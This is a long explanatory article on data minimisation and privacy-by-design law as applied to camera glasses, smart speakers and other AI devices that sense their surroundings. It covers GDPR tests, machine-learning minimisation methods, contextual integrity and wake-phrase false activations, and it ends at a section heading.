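# Data minimisation for AI systems that observe the physical environment, and what privacy-by-design law requires of them

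## What data minimisation means and what these systems record

Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation may collect and use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. It is a basic principle of European data protection law, and versions of it appear in privacy laws around the world. Privacy by design is the related idea that engineers should build privacy protection into a system and its default settings from the start.

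Legislators wrote the data minimisation rule with records such as card indexes, customer databases and forms in mind. In the last few years, companies have started selling AI assistants that take input from a camera or microphone and answer questions about the user's surroundings. Camera glasses are the best-known kind. Someone who wears them on a bus and asks about a poster may also record the other passengers, and perhaps the phone screen of the person in the next seat. It is not obvious which of those data are needed for the purpose, or who is responsible for the rest.

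### The rule and its three tests

The data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a face or a voice can be enough, even without a name. Processing means almost anything one can do with data, from recording to deletion. The main duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to process the data.

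The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, says data are adequate if they suffice for the stated purpose, relevant if they have a rational link to it, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation holds no more than the purpose needs. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant when the next bus leaves, and the assistant photographs the timetable. A photo too dark to read is inadequate. A sound recording of the queue is irrelevant because it has no link to the question. A sharp photo of the whole bus stop, faces included, answers the question but records more than is necessary if a photo of the timetable alone would have done.

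Adequacy is easy to overlook, and it is in tension with the other two tests. An assistant that blurs so much of the picture that it misreads the timetable does not comply, even if the blurring was meant as a precaution.

*Data Minimization (Article 5(1)(c) GDPR)*, a commentary by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, treats the three tests as a form of proportionality. They set no absolute limit on the volume of data, so a hospital may hold far more about a patient than a bus app may hold about a passenger. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

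Minimisation depends on a fixed purpose, which is why the GDPR pairs it with purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The Data Protection Commission adds that the organisation must settle these purposes by the time it collects the data. Without these requirements, minimisation would restrict very little, because a company that gives its purpose as "improving our services" can call almost any recording necessary.

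The related principle of storage limitation, in Article 5(1)(e), lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Privacy Security Academy's *When Less is More* (2023), a set of notes for practitioners, quotes Irish guidance that the storage period must be "a strict minimum". A photo of a bus timetable might need to be kept for only a few seconds.

### Where the two ideas came from

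Data minimisation began as a response to government mainframes. In 1973 *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens*, a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, proposed a code of fair information practices. The code ruled out secret databases, gave people a way to see and correct their records, and barred reuse for a new purpose without consent, an early form of purpose limitation. The privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added an explicit limit on collection in 1980. A year later the Council of Europe's Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on data protection, required personal data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive".

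The EU's 1995 directive adopted that wording almost unchanged. The GDPR replaced "not excessive" with "limited to what is necessary", which is stricter on its face. German law had meanwhile developed its own principle, data economy (*Datensparsamkeit*), under which designers should use as little personal data as possible. Helbing distinguishes the GDPR's rule from this principle because the GDPR limits data to what is necessary for a purpose.

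Ann Cavoukian, who became Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, in 1997, developed privacy by design during the 1990s. In 1995 the Ontario commissioner's office and the Dutch data protection authority published a joint study of "privacy-enhancing technologies", which argued that many computer systems could work without identifying their users. Cavoukian extended this idea from particular techniques to an organisation's whole approach to product design, and later set it out in seven principles. One of them is that privacy should be the default setting, so that a person who does nothing is still protected. The EU made the idea binding in Article 25 of the GDPR, under the name "data protection by design and by default".

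### The devices

CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes four kinds of smart glasses in *Smart glasses*, its 2026 compendium of positions from the G7 countries' privacy authorities. Basic models play music and handle calls, mostly without AI. Standard models, the most common in shops, add a voice assistant and often a camera. Augmented reality models also have a screen in the lens, and mixed reality models place virtual objects in the scene. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026), a survey of research on smart glasses, traces them back to 2013 and to early products such as Google Glass and Snap's Spectacles. According to the survey, those products lacked, among other things, any way to understand a scene in real time.

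Other devices raise much the same problem:

- Phone assistants with a live camera, such as those in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT apps, let the user point the phone at something and talk about it.
- Smart speakers listen for a wake phrase at home. Amazon (2026) announced five new Alexa devices in October, among them a display with a 16-inch screen.
- Recording pendants and similar wearables turn conversations into notes. Amazon (2026) also launched two of these in October under the Bee brand, one to wear and one that attaches to a phone.
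- Home robots need to see in order to move. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses*, a guide from the German digital industry association, describes robot vacuum cleaners that map rooms with cameras, lasers or distance sensors.

According to Bitkom, none of these devices depends on deliberate input any longer, and all of them can sense their surroundings continuously or when the situation requires it.

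Sales of smart glasses are growing fast, though estimates of the growth rate differ. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, according to heise online's *Meta sold seven million smart glasses*, which cites the annual report of Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports that a record 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 127% from a year earlier. Meta accounted for over 80% of them, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*, which covers the same research. Counterpoint, a rival research firm, put the growth at 263%, according to Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*.

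These figures cannot all be counts of the same thing. Omdia's growth rate implies sales of about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If Meta alone sold seven million that year, it sold more than five million of them in the second half, so 4.2 million would not be a record. Presumably the firms define the category differently, or they count deliveries to shops while EssilorLuxottica counts something else.

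Growth in the smart glasses market seems to be slowing. *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted about 2.25 million glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026, up 167%. In the second quarter, IDC counted 2.494 million audio and camera glasses, some of which have no camera. That was up only 54%, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 (*IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%*, 2026). Third-quarter sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses slowed from their pace earlier in the year, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. The story adds that Google planned to launch its own glasses by the end of the year. IDC (2026) still forecasts 13.6 million glasses without displays for 2026 and 27.3 million for 2030.

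People have used smart speakers for much longer. An Amazon manager said at a launch event in October 2026 that customers in Japan had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times in three years, according to the Japanese report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). That averages about 27 million interactions a day.

### What people gain, and what they think of it

Blind and partially sighted people have the most to gain from smart glasses. CNPD's *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority, lists functions such as navigating, reading out a sign or menu, and describing the surroundings. These may be merely convenient for sighted users, but they can allow someone who cannot see the menu to manage without help. The G7 compendium from the CNIL mentions research on glasses that warn people with peripheral vision loss of hazards. It also lists uses at work,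 such as by surgeons who stream an operation to a distant colleague and warehouse staff who need both hands free.

Blind users' own privacy is also at stake. A blind person who needs help reading a bank letter may have more privacy with an AI assistant than with a neighbour. But blind users cannot look over the picture before it leaves the device, so the usual advice to check what is in the shot is of little use to the people who need the product most.

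Surveys show that people are both curious and uneasy about smart glasses. The French authority, CNIL, surveyed 2,128 adults online between 22 and 29 January 2026, and 67% thought that smart glasses pose a risk to people's privacy. It published the result that June in *Smart glasses* (2026), a public warning. Respondents worried about consent, deepfakes and where the recordings end up. In Germany, a representative survey for Bitkom found that 43% of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to. In the same survey, 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% thought it important that glasses show clearly when they are recording.

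Bitkom's first two figures add up to 119%, so at least 19% of those asked are open to wearing the glasses but do not want to face someone else wearing them. Neither sponsor is neutral, since one is a regulator about to start work on the subject and the other is a trade association, but their results are broadly consistent.

### The path of the data in six steps

Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses holds up a letter in her kitchen and asks what it says. Her husband is at the table with a laptop open. The data from the glasses can then pass through six steps.

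1. A trigger starts the device. It may be a wake phrase, a button press or a detected sound. With AI glasses there is often a second trigger inside the first: as the CNIL describes it, the wearer asks a question and the AI system switches on the camera or microphone if it needs one to answer.
2. The sensors capture the scene, here a photo and the sound of the question, perhaps with the time and location.
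3. Software on the glasses or the paired phone filters the recording. It can crop the picture to the letter, blur the husband's face or discard the sound. A manufacturer can also leave this step out.
4. The device uploads what remains to a server, where a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, reads the letter. The CNPD remarks that users are often unaware of this transfer.
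5. The company, the wearer or both store something: the photo, a transcript of the question, the answer, a log entry.
6. Someone reuses the stored data for another purpose, such as training the next model. The CNIL compendium notes that this was not the primary purpose of the recording, and that the company therefore needs a valid legal ground for it.

The order of the steps matters. If the software crops the laptop out at step three, nobody can steal its image from a server at step five or train a model on it at step six. A promise at step six not to train on the data protects only against that use, and by then the company already holds the data.

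A system can also delete a recording but keep personal information taken from it. Amazon describes Bee as private because it processes audio in real time and then deletes it, but the product is designed to turn conversations into summaries and reminders. If a friend mentions an illness over lunch and the summary includes it, that information remains after the audio is deleted. The CNIL compendium reports a similar point from Japan's privacy authority, which says that the operator of an advertising screen with a built-in camera must state that it uses the age or gender read from a face to choose an advertisement, even if it deletes each face image immediately.

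### Why a scene is harder to minimise than a form

On a web form, minimisation is mostly editing. If a shop does not need a customer's date of birth, its designer deletes the box. A camera has no boxes. Zhang and colleagues give a formal description of what a pair of smart glasses takes in at time $t$ that makes the difference plain. In shortened notation:

$$o_t = \{I, A, U, P, G, D\}$$

Here $I$ is what the camera captures, $A$ is speech and background sound, $U$ is motion and location, $P$ covers gaze, hands, objects and body pose, $G$ is the user's explicit input, and $D$ is the state of the device, including its permissions and privacy policies. The first five cover the recent past as well as the present moment. Few products collect all six, but $G$ is only one item on this list, whereas a web form consists almost entirely of $G$, the things a person chose to enter.

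The survey's engineering goal also differs from the legal one. Zhang and colleagues want a system that is as useful as possible while delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption each stay below a set maximum. An engineer working to that goal may let privacy risk rise to its maximum. Article 5(1)(c) instead limits data to what the task needs, so a recording that adds very little risk still breaks the rule if the purpose could be achieved without it.

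Glasses worn in a street or an office mostly record bystanders, people whose image, voice or belongings the device captures although they are not its user. Someone filling in a form usually gives their own data and can stop halfway, but bystanders have accepted no terms and cannot change the device's settings. The CNIL contrasts glasses, which film whatever the wearer looks at, with a phone, which its owner has to take out and aim. Bystanders who do not know about a recording will not ask anyone to delete it. The wearer may have no duties under the GDPR, because the household exemption leaves purely personal activity outside the law.

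A single frame can also hold many personal details. The kitchen photo contains a face, an open laptop, a letter with a name and address, and perhaps a view from the window that identifies the street. Each may be harmless alone, but together they can link a named man to his home, his employer and, if the letter comes from a clinic, his health, which is among the kinds of data the GDPR protects most strictly. Motion sensors record details that nobody in the room could see, and the CNIL compendium reports warnings from European authorities that these readings can reveal a wearer's mood or physical health.

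A designer cannot list in advance what will be in the frame, and the data the system needs depends on the question. The system needs to keep only the letter if the woman asks about it, but the letter is the first thing it should remove if she asks whether the milk on the counter is out of date. To remove the letter, the system has to find it in the picture.

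## Deciding which data a task needs

The GDPR sets no numerical threshold for "necessary" data, but an engineer deciding how much of a kitchen photo to upload needs a test that software can apply. Machine learning researchers have proposed setting a limit on how much worse the system may perform, then looking for the smallest set of data that keeps it within that limit. This works fairly well for a model with one fixed job, such as predicting who will repay a loan, but much less well for an assistant that answers whatever its user asks.

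### Necessity as an optimisation problem

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, compared six data protection laws and turned their shared core into an optimisation problem. Picture a table with one row for each of $n$ people and one column for each of $p$ attributes, such as age or income. A company wants to train a model on this table to predict something about each person. The problem is to delete as many cells as possible without making the model much worse:

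$$\min_{B \in \{\perp,1\}^{n \times p}} \|B\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\hat{\theta}; X, Y) - J(\theta^{*}; X, Y) \le \alpha$$

$$\text{where} \quad \hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i \odot B_i),\, y_i\big)$$

- $X$ is the full table and $x_i$ is the row for person $i$. $Y$ holds the correct answers, and $y_i$ is the answer for person $i$.
- $B$ is a grid of the same size as the table, with a 1 for every cell the company keeps and a $\perp$ for every cell it deletes. $B_i$ is row $i$ of the grid, and $\{\perp,1\}^{n \times p}$ is the set of all possible grids.
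- $\|B\|_1$ is the number of 1s in the grid, which is the number of cells kept.
- $\odot$ multiplies two rows entry by entry, so $x_i \odot B_i$ is what remains of a person's row after the deletions.
- $f_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong prediction.
- $J$ is the average penalty over all $n$ people, measured on the full table.
- $\theta^{*}$ stands for the parameters the model learns from the full table, and $\hat{\theta}$ for those it learns from the reduced one.
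- $\alpha$, which is zero or more, is the drop in quality the company will tolerate.

Purpose limitation enters through $J$, because calculating $J$ requires first deciding what the model is for. Each person has a separate row in $B$, so the necessary data can differ from person to person. In Ganesh and colleagues' example, income matters for every loan applicant, but the importance of medical history varies.

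An algorithm can find the smallest dataset for a given $\alpha$, but someone has to choose $\alpha$, and that choice involves most of the legal judgement. A 2% drop in accuracy may mean nothing to a telemarketer but matter a great deal to someone who relies on a device to read medicine labels.

The problem is too hard to solve exactly, so Ganesh and colleagues used algorithms that fix the number of cells to keep and look for the best model. They tested these on the records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign and on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, among other datasets. The best algorithm for the bank data kept 18.75% of the table with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop.

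Many different sets of cells could make up that 18.75%. The researchers ran the same algorithm five times on the bank data, each time deleting three quarters of the cells, and no two of the remaining sets overlapped by more than 25.51%. If overlap means the share of one run's cells that another run also kept, two random quarters of the table would overlap by about as much. A regulator can therefore show that a company holds too much data, but will struggle to show that any particular item is unnecessary, because the company could reply that the item belongs to one of the many small sets that would be enough.

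Another practical problem is that the method starts from the full table. Ganesh and colleagues say it is meant for someone selecting from data already gathered. A camera system that used it would have to record everyone in the room before selecting the data the task needs.

### When to stop, and how coarse to be

A company that has not yet collected its data needs a stopping rule. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, base theirs on the observation that a model's performance tends to pass through three phases as it gets more data. At first it is poor, then it improves steadily, and finally extra data hardly help. They argue that collection in the last phase is hard to defend as necessary. If $\sigma_M(n)$ is the performance of model $M$ after training on $n$ items, the company should stop once

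$$\frac{d\sigma_M}{dn} \le t$$

where $t$ is the smallest improvement per extra item that still justifies collecting it.

Their system, FIDO, collects a small batch, fits a separate curve to each phase, estimates the slope and decides whether to continue. The researchers tested it on film ratings from MovieLens and business ratings from GoogleLocal. In one GoogleLocal test, collection was meant to stop once each extra rating reduced squared error by less than two ten-millionths. The right stopping point, calculated from all the results, was 42% of the available ratings, and FIDO stopped at 41%. The usual method, which fits one curve to the whole process, stopped at 62%, so a company using it in good faith would have collected almost 50% more ratings than it needed.

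A stopping rule for the whole system can still be wrong for some users. For roughly a fifth of users in each dataset, predictions got worse as the system collected more data. The researchers warn, however, that measurements for single users are noisy. They also point out that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data, then truthfully report that the model needs it. Their method treats all ratings as about equally sensitive, which is reasonable for films but not for the contents of a camera frame.

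Both of these methods concern training data. An assistant answering a question is using a model that already exists, and what matters is how much it needs as input. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, tackle this by making inputs coarser. They train a decision tree to imitate the model, use the tree's branching points to divide each attribute into ranges, and merge the ranges until accuracy falls to a chosen limit. An exact age might become a ten-year band. To measure how much information a range $G$ hides, they divide its width by the width of the whole domain $D$:

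$$\text{NCP}(G) = \frac{\max(G) - \min(G)}{\max(D) - \min(D)}$$

If ages run from 0 to 120, the band from 30 to 40 scores 10/120, or about 0.08, and withholding the age scores 1. A higher score means less detail is disclosed, which is better as long as the model still works. One could treat location the same way, sending only the country when the question does not require the street.

Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research in this area, define data minimisation broadly enough to cover all of these methods, as any change to the data that leaves less information for at least one possible adversary to see. They distinguish six adversaries by whether each can access training data before or after processing, a user's input before or after processing, stored data, or the finished model. Minimisation can be horizontal, which means fewer records (such as taking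 fewer photos), or vertical, which means less information in each record (such as cropping the photos). Taking fewer photos lowers the total exposure but does not protect a person who appears in a remaining photo.

Staab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate data minimisation. Researchers disagree on how to measure usefulness, privacy and the trade-off between them, and have no common dataset. They also have not settled whether a small gain in a model's accuracy justifies keeping much more data, which is a case companies are likely to bring to regulators.

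### Less data can still identify people

One would expect a system that holds less data to leak less. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by attacking their own reduced datasets. In the re-identification attack, the attacker has a person's record and ranks the reduced records by how well they match it. The score is

$$\text{RIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the correct match in the attacker's ranking for person $i$. A score of 1 means the attacker's first guess is always right.

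For the handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 even after most algorithms had deleted about 80% of the data. Each image has so many pixels that a fifth of them is still enough to tell it from the others. The risk was lower for the bank data, but there too it sometimes failed to fall as the dataset shrank. A second attack tried to fill in the deleted values using statistics about similar data. It restored a large part of digit images that had lost half their pixels, and the risk remained significant even at the smallest dataset sizes.

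The re-identification test is harsh because the attacker already had the complete original records and only had to match them. Such an attacker is more like a suspicious spouse than a stranger who finds a stolen file. Still, the result is evidence against measuring minimisation by volume alone. A photo can lose 95% of its pixels and still identify someone if the remaining 5% contain a name and address.

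As a partial remedy, the researchers gave each attribute a privacy score that made the algorithm more likely to delete attributes with many distinct values. A weight, $\beta$, set how much the score counted. On the digits, $\beta = 1.5$ cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. Raising $\beta$ to 3 gave a worse trade-off, though still a better one than ignoring privacy. So the choice of which data to delete matters at least as much as the amount, and an algorithm that selects data only for usefulness will not reliably choose well.

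### Purposes nobody can list in advance

All these methods need a fixed task. To calculate $J$, an engineer needs a set of questions with known answers. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has no such set, because users may ask about a letter, a rash or the rules of a card game. If the purpose were to answer every possible question, everything in view would be necessary, because a user could ask about any of it.

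A company can avoid the problem by naming a broader purpose, such as "improving services". Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues observe in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) that companies tend to do this. European authorities have long objected to such wording. In 2013 the Article 29 Working Party, the group in which they then worked together, issued an opinion on purpose limitation. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in its summary, *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance*, that the opinion lists "improving user experience" among the purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

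The EDPB, which has since replaced the Working Party, treats carrying out a user's request and improving the machine learning model as separate purposes in its guidelines on voice assistants. A recording needed to answer a request is therefore not automatically needed for AI training. According to CMS's *EDPB Guidelines on Virtual Voice Assistants*, a law firm's note on the draft version, a company needs no prior consent to carry out a request but does need consent before staff review recordings to improve the assistant.

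Memory features are harder to judge. An assistant that remembers conversations is useful because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. If a user says "remember where I parked", storage is the task, and the system can work out that it needs the location, and perhaps a photo of the level number, until the user drives away. If an assistant stores everything it hears in case it proves useful, there is no task against which to judge whether it needs any of that data. The Article 29 Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), a press release on the same opinion, accepts that data may turn out to be useful for purposes nobody specified at first, and would allow further use within careful limits. But it also stresses the value of honouring what people expected when they provided their data, and a friend who mentions a divorce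 over lunch did not provide that information to the assistant.

### Treating each request as the purpose

The most promising answer is to define the purpose much more narrowly. Kochar and colleagues propose tying minimisation to tasks the user has authorised, rather than to purposes the company has specified. For example, "Tell me when the next bus leaves" is a specific purpose that ends when the user has the answer.

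Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, worked out a formal version for written messages to a chatbot. For each personal detail in a message, software can keep it, make it vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") or remove it. The aim is to find the combination that solves

$$\max_{a} \; \text{Priv}\big(\tau(x;a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Util}\big(R(F(\tau(x;a)))\big) \ge \gamma$$

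Here $x$ is the message, $a$ lists one action for each personal detail, and $\tau(x;a)$ is the message after those actions. $F$ is the AI model, and $R$ puts the hidden details back into its answer. Priv and Util measure privacy and usefulness, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. This formulation reverses the priorities in the smart glasses survey by Zhang and colleagues and comes closer to Article 5(1)(c), because it treats any disclosure beyond what a good enough answer needs as excess.

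Zhou and colleagues searched for the best combination for nine models, starting from the most heavily censored version of each message and restoring details until the answer passed. With everyday chat messages, GPT-5 still gave acceptable answers after the software removed 85.7% of the personal details and made another 8.6% vaguer. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the software could remove only 19.3% and had to leave 69.7% untouched. The data a task needs therefore depends on the model as well as the question. This complicates design, because the small models that fit on a phone or a pair of glasses need more personal details, while models that need fewer usually run on a company's servers.

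The search is more useful for measuring minimisation than for doing it, because someone must first send the full message. The search checks the chat answers by comparing them with the model's answer to that message. A working product would have to predict what the model needs without trial runs, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025 did this badly. They usually disclosed too much, often by making a detail vaguer when they could have removed it.

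A request in ordinary language does not specify which data it requires. Kochar and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call this the semantic boundary problem. Several research groups are trying to address it by separating questions that are easy to confuse. *Minim* (2026), a system for AI agents that operate websites, scores each item on a page once for how sensitive it is and once for how necessary it is to the task. *PrivacySkills* (2026) tests whether agents avoid opening personal records they do not need, whereas a test for leaks would catch only what they did with the records afterwards. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Malayil and colleagues, 2026) separates relevance from necessity in images. If someone asks what colour a man's jacket is, the man is the relevant part of the picture, but his face and name badge are unnecessary.

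Zaree and colleagues leave out of scope whether the user should be allowed to make the request at all. If a wearer looks at a woman on a train and asks who she is, the system needs only her face. A test based on the request alone would remove everyone else from the picture and upload her face.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, applies directly to the woman on the train. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting where it takes place. Kochar and colleagues list five features that describe a flow. These are the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality. It is fine for a patient to tell a doctor about an illness. If the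 doctor then tells the patient's employer, the information and the person it is about stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine. The woman on the train has shown her face to other passengers under the ordinary norms of public transport, which do not include passing it to a company that will supply her name.

The two tests can also give conflicting results in the other direction. A grandfather in the background of a birthday video may be delighted to be there, although recording the cake did not require filming him.

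Contextual integrity is hard to apply to camera glasses because it requires norms, and those for camera glasses have not settled. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six situations that varied by place and by whether the people knew each other. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing, and more requests for prior consent, than wearers were willing to offer. In sensitive places, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. A designer would therefore have to decide whose norms to follow. Wang and colleagues conclude that protection should vary with the setting, from a clear signal in public spaces to automatic protection in sensitive ones, which would at least avoid requiring strangers to negotiate with each other.

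Neither test can replace the other. Article 5(1)(c) makes necessity a legal requirement, so a company cannot escape it by arguing that people expect to be filmed. But what is necessary depends on the request, and some requests are themselves unacceptable. Brazil's law, one of the six that Ganesh and colleagues examined, already combines the two tests to some extent, since it requires processing to fit the stated purposes "in accordance with the context of the processing". Staab and colleagues list using contextual integrity in AI agents' minimisation decisions as an open research question. It would be sensible to ask first whether the data flow is acceptable at all, and then how little data the task needs.

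### A medicine box on the kitchen table

Suppose a man wearing camera glasses holds up a box of tablets and asks, "When does this expire?" His mother is sitting across the table, talking, and a bank letter lies next to the box. The request needs very little of this:

| Data | What the request needs |
|---|---|
| The box | The printed date and any label beside it, such as "EXP", sharp enough to read |
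| The mother, the bank letter and the room | Nothing |
| Sound | The words of the question, as text |
| Time | Nothing, though "Has this expired?" would need today's date |
| Location | Nothing, or at most the country |
| Account details | Only what the system needs to return the answer to the right device |
| Storage | The picture until the man has his answer, and the sound until software has turned it into text |

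A medicine box may carry a date of manufacture as well as an expiry date, so a crop that shows only digits could produce a confident wrong answer. If the date reads 03/04/27, the system may also need to know which country the box comes from to tell March from April. It can usually get that from the language on the packaging, which is less revealing than the man's location. Because a mistake might lead someone to take expired medicine, the system should tolerate little error, which justifies a slightly generous crop around the date. The crop should still exclude the letter, which probably has dates of its own and could only confuse the model.

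The name of the drug is the hardest item to leave out, because it is often printed in large type close to the date. It can also reveal an illness, which is why Zaree and colleagues count medication labels among their sensitive types. The question requires neither the drug's name nor the pharmacy's sticker with the patient's name. If software on the glasses can find the date precisely enough to cut out everything else, it can quite possibly read the date too, and then nothing needs to be uploaded.

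The microphone will pick up the mother's voice along with her son's. The system needs none of her words, and it doesn't need the sound of either voice once it has the words of the question. The glasses may also use the position of the man's hand or the direction of his gaze to work out what "this" refers to, but they no longer need that information once they have found the box.

A designer could reasonably hesitate over whether to store the picture. The man may then ask, "And how many should I take?" If the system has deleted the picture, he must hold up the box again, and the camera will record his mother a second time. Keeping an uncropped picture on the glasses for a minute or two, until the conversation is over, seems defensible. It is much harder to defend keeping it on a server, or keeping it until next week in case he asks again.

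The follow-up question also changes which data are necessary. To say how many tablets he should take, the assistant needs the drug's name and strength, and perhaps the dosage instructions on the pharmacy's sticker, but still not the patient's name. If the tablets are his mother's, she would expect her son to read the box and would probably not mind if he asked a pharmacist about it. The system cannot tell from the picture whether she would accept the same information going to a technology company from glasses she may not have noticed.

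## Limiting when sensors record and how much they capture

The surest way to protect people near a device is not to record them. A manufacturer can collect less data by making the sensors record less often or by choosing sensors that capture less each time. But to record only when the user wants it to, a hands-free device needs a sensor that stays on all the time to detect that moment.

### How a wake-phrase detector works

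On a push-to-talk device, speech recognition runs only after someone presses a button. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of accidental activations, contrasts this with smart speakers, which take in sound continuously so that people can use them from across the room. A speaker cannot recognise its wake phrase without also processing everything else people say. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), a paper on detecting when speech is meant for a device, assumes for illustration that a home speaker picks up about 100 stretches of speech an hour and that people address about 8% of them to it, so the speaker would process about 92 that are not meant for it.

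Apple has described how its devices detect "Siri" and "Hey Siri":

1. The microphone feeds a ring buffer, a block of memory of fixed size in which new sound overwrites the oldest.
2. A small neural network on a low-power processor analyses the sound as it arrives. For each slice it estimates the probability of 23 states: three for each of seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background noise. Another algorithm combines these estimates into a score for the whole phrase.
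3. If the score is too low, the device discards the sound. If it is high enough, the main processor runs a larger and more accurate model on the same stretch. A phone also checks whether the voice belongs to its owner.
4. If those checks succeed, the device starts on the request, but further software examines everything the person said and can still cancel the activation. "Siri, what time is it?" sounds like a request, whereas "Let's go grab lunch" does not.

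Apple runs all of these checks on the device if the hardware is recent enough. Other assistants upload the audio before the checks are finished. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey, describes a common setup where the device sends the suspected wake phrase and the words after it to a server, which checks for the phrase again with more powerful software. For Google's assistant, this second check greatly reduced false alarms and only slightly increased the number of missed requests. But it doesn't prevent collection, because the company has already received the recording by the time the server rejects it.

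The ring buffer limits what the device holds while it waits, so someone who broke into a speaker's memory would find only a short stretch of recent sound. After a false activation, however, the device treats the next words as a request and may upload them, which the buffer does not prevent.

### Missed and false activations

Every detector of this kind has a threshold, and whoever sets it has to trade one error against another. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, built a detector from a general speech recognition model. It activates if

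$$\cos\big(z(x),\, r\big) \ge \tau$$

where $x$ is the latest 1.5 seconds of sound, $z(x)$ is a list of numbers summarising it, and $r$ is the average of such lists for 40 sample recordings of the wake phrase. The cosine measures how closely the two match, and $\tau$ is the threshold. A higher $\tau$ means fewer false activations but more missed requests.

The researchers tested two versions on the phrase "Hey Snips". For each, they chose the threshold that missed the fewest requests while allowing at most half a false alarm an hour on a set of trial recordings. On new recordings, the full version produced 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.51% of requests. A version with about 37% fewer parameters produced 0.26 an hour and missed 6.72%. Fewer false alarms usually come with more missed requests, as they did here, though this comparison is between two models rather than two settings of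 one model. The full version would produce about 11 false alarms a day if people talked without a break, as they did in the test recordings, so an ordinary home should have fewer.

A missed request annoys the user, who repeats it and may complain to the manufacturer, while a false activation records whoever happens to be talking, and they may never find out. A company that sets its activation threshold by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to set it too low to protect bystanders.

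Engineers can soften the trade-off, usually by processing more data in doubtful cases. Apple's article *Hey Siri* describes a detector with two thresholds. If a score falls between them, the phone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds in case the user tries again. *Progressive Voice Trigger Detection*, a later Apple paper by Sigtia, Bridle and colleagues (2020), describes a detector that processes the words after an unclear trigger phrase before accepting or rejecting it. This cut the rate of missed activations by 66% and delayed only 3% of genuine ones.

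Checking the speaker's identity can also reduce false activations. Apple lists three sources of these: the owner says something that sounds like "Hey Siri", such as "seriously"; another person says "Hey Siri"; or another person says something similar, such as "cereal". A voice check can catch the last two. It requires a statistical profile of the owner's voice, which Apple stores on the device, so the phone holds more data about its owner to record less of everyone else. That seems reasonable on a personal phone, but it is harder to arrange for a kitchen speaker that the whole family uses.

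Commercial smart speakers have regularly activated by mistake. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, a 2020 study, researchers played 134 hours of television from 12 shows, twice, near popular speakers in the United States and Britain. They observed up to 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, one in ten false activations lasted at least ten seconds. The hourly and per-word rates imply that the shows averaged about 110 words a minute, so ten seconds is enough for about 18 words, which could easily include a name and a diagnosis.

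*When Speakers Are All Ears*, the Mon(IoT)r Lab's project page, gives preliminary results from the same experiments. The researchers found no evidence that the speakers recorded constantly, but only 8.44% of activations recurred in at least three quarters of repeated tests. People therefore cannot learn which words to avoid, and an investigator who replays a conversation may not get the same result. Detectors have changed since 2020, and the data protection authority in Hamburg has run its own wake-phrase tests.

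### Deliberate triggers for cameras

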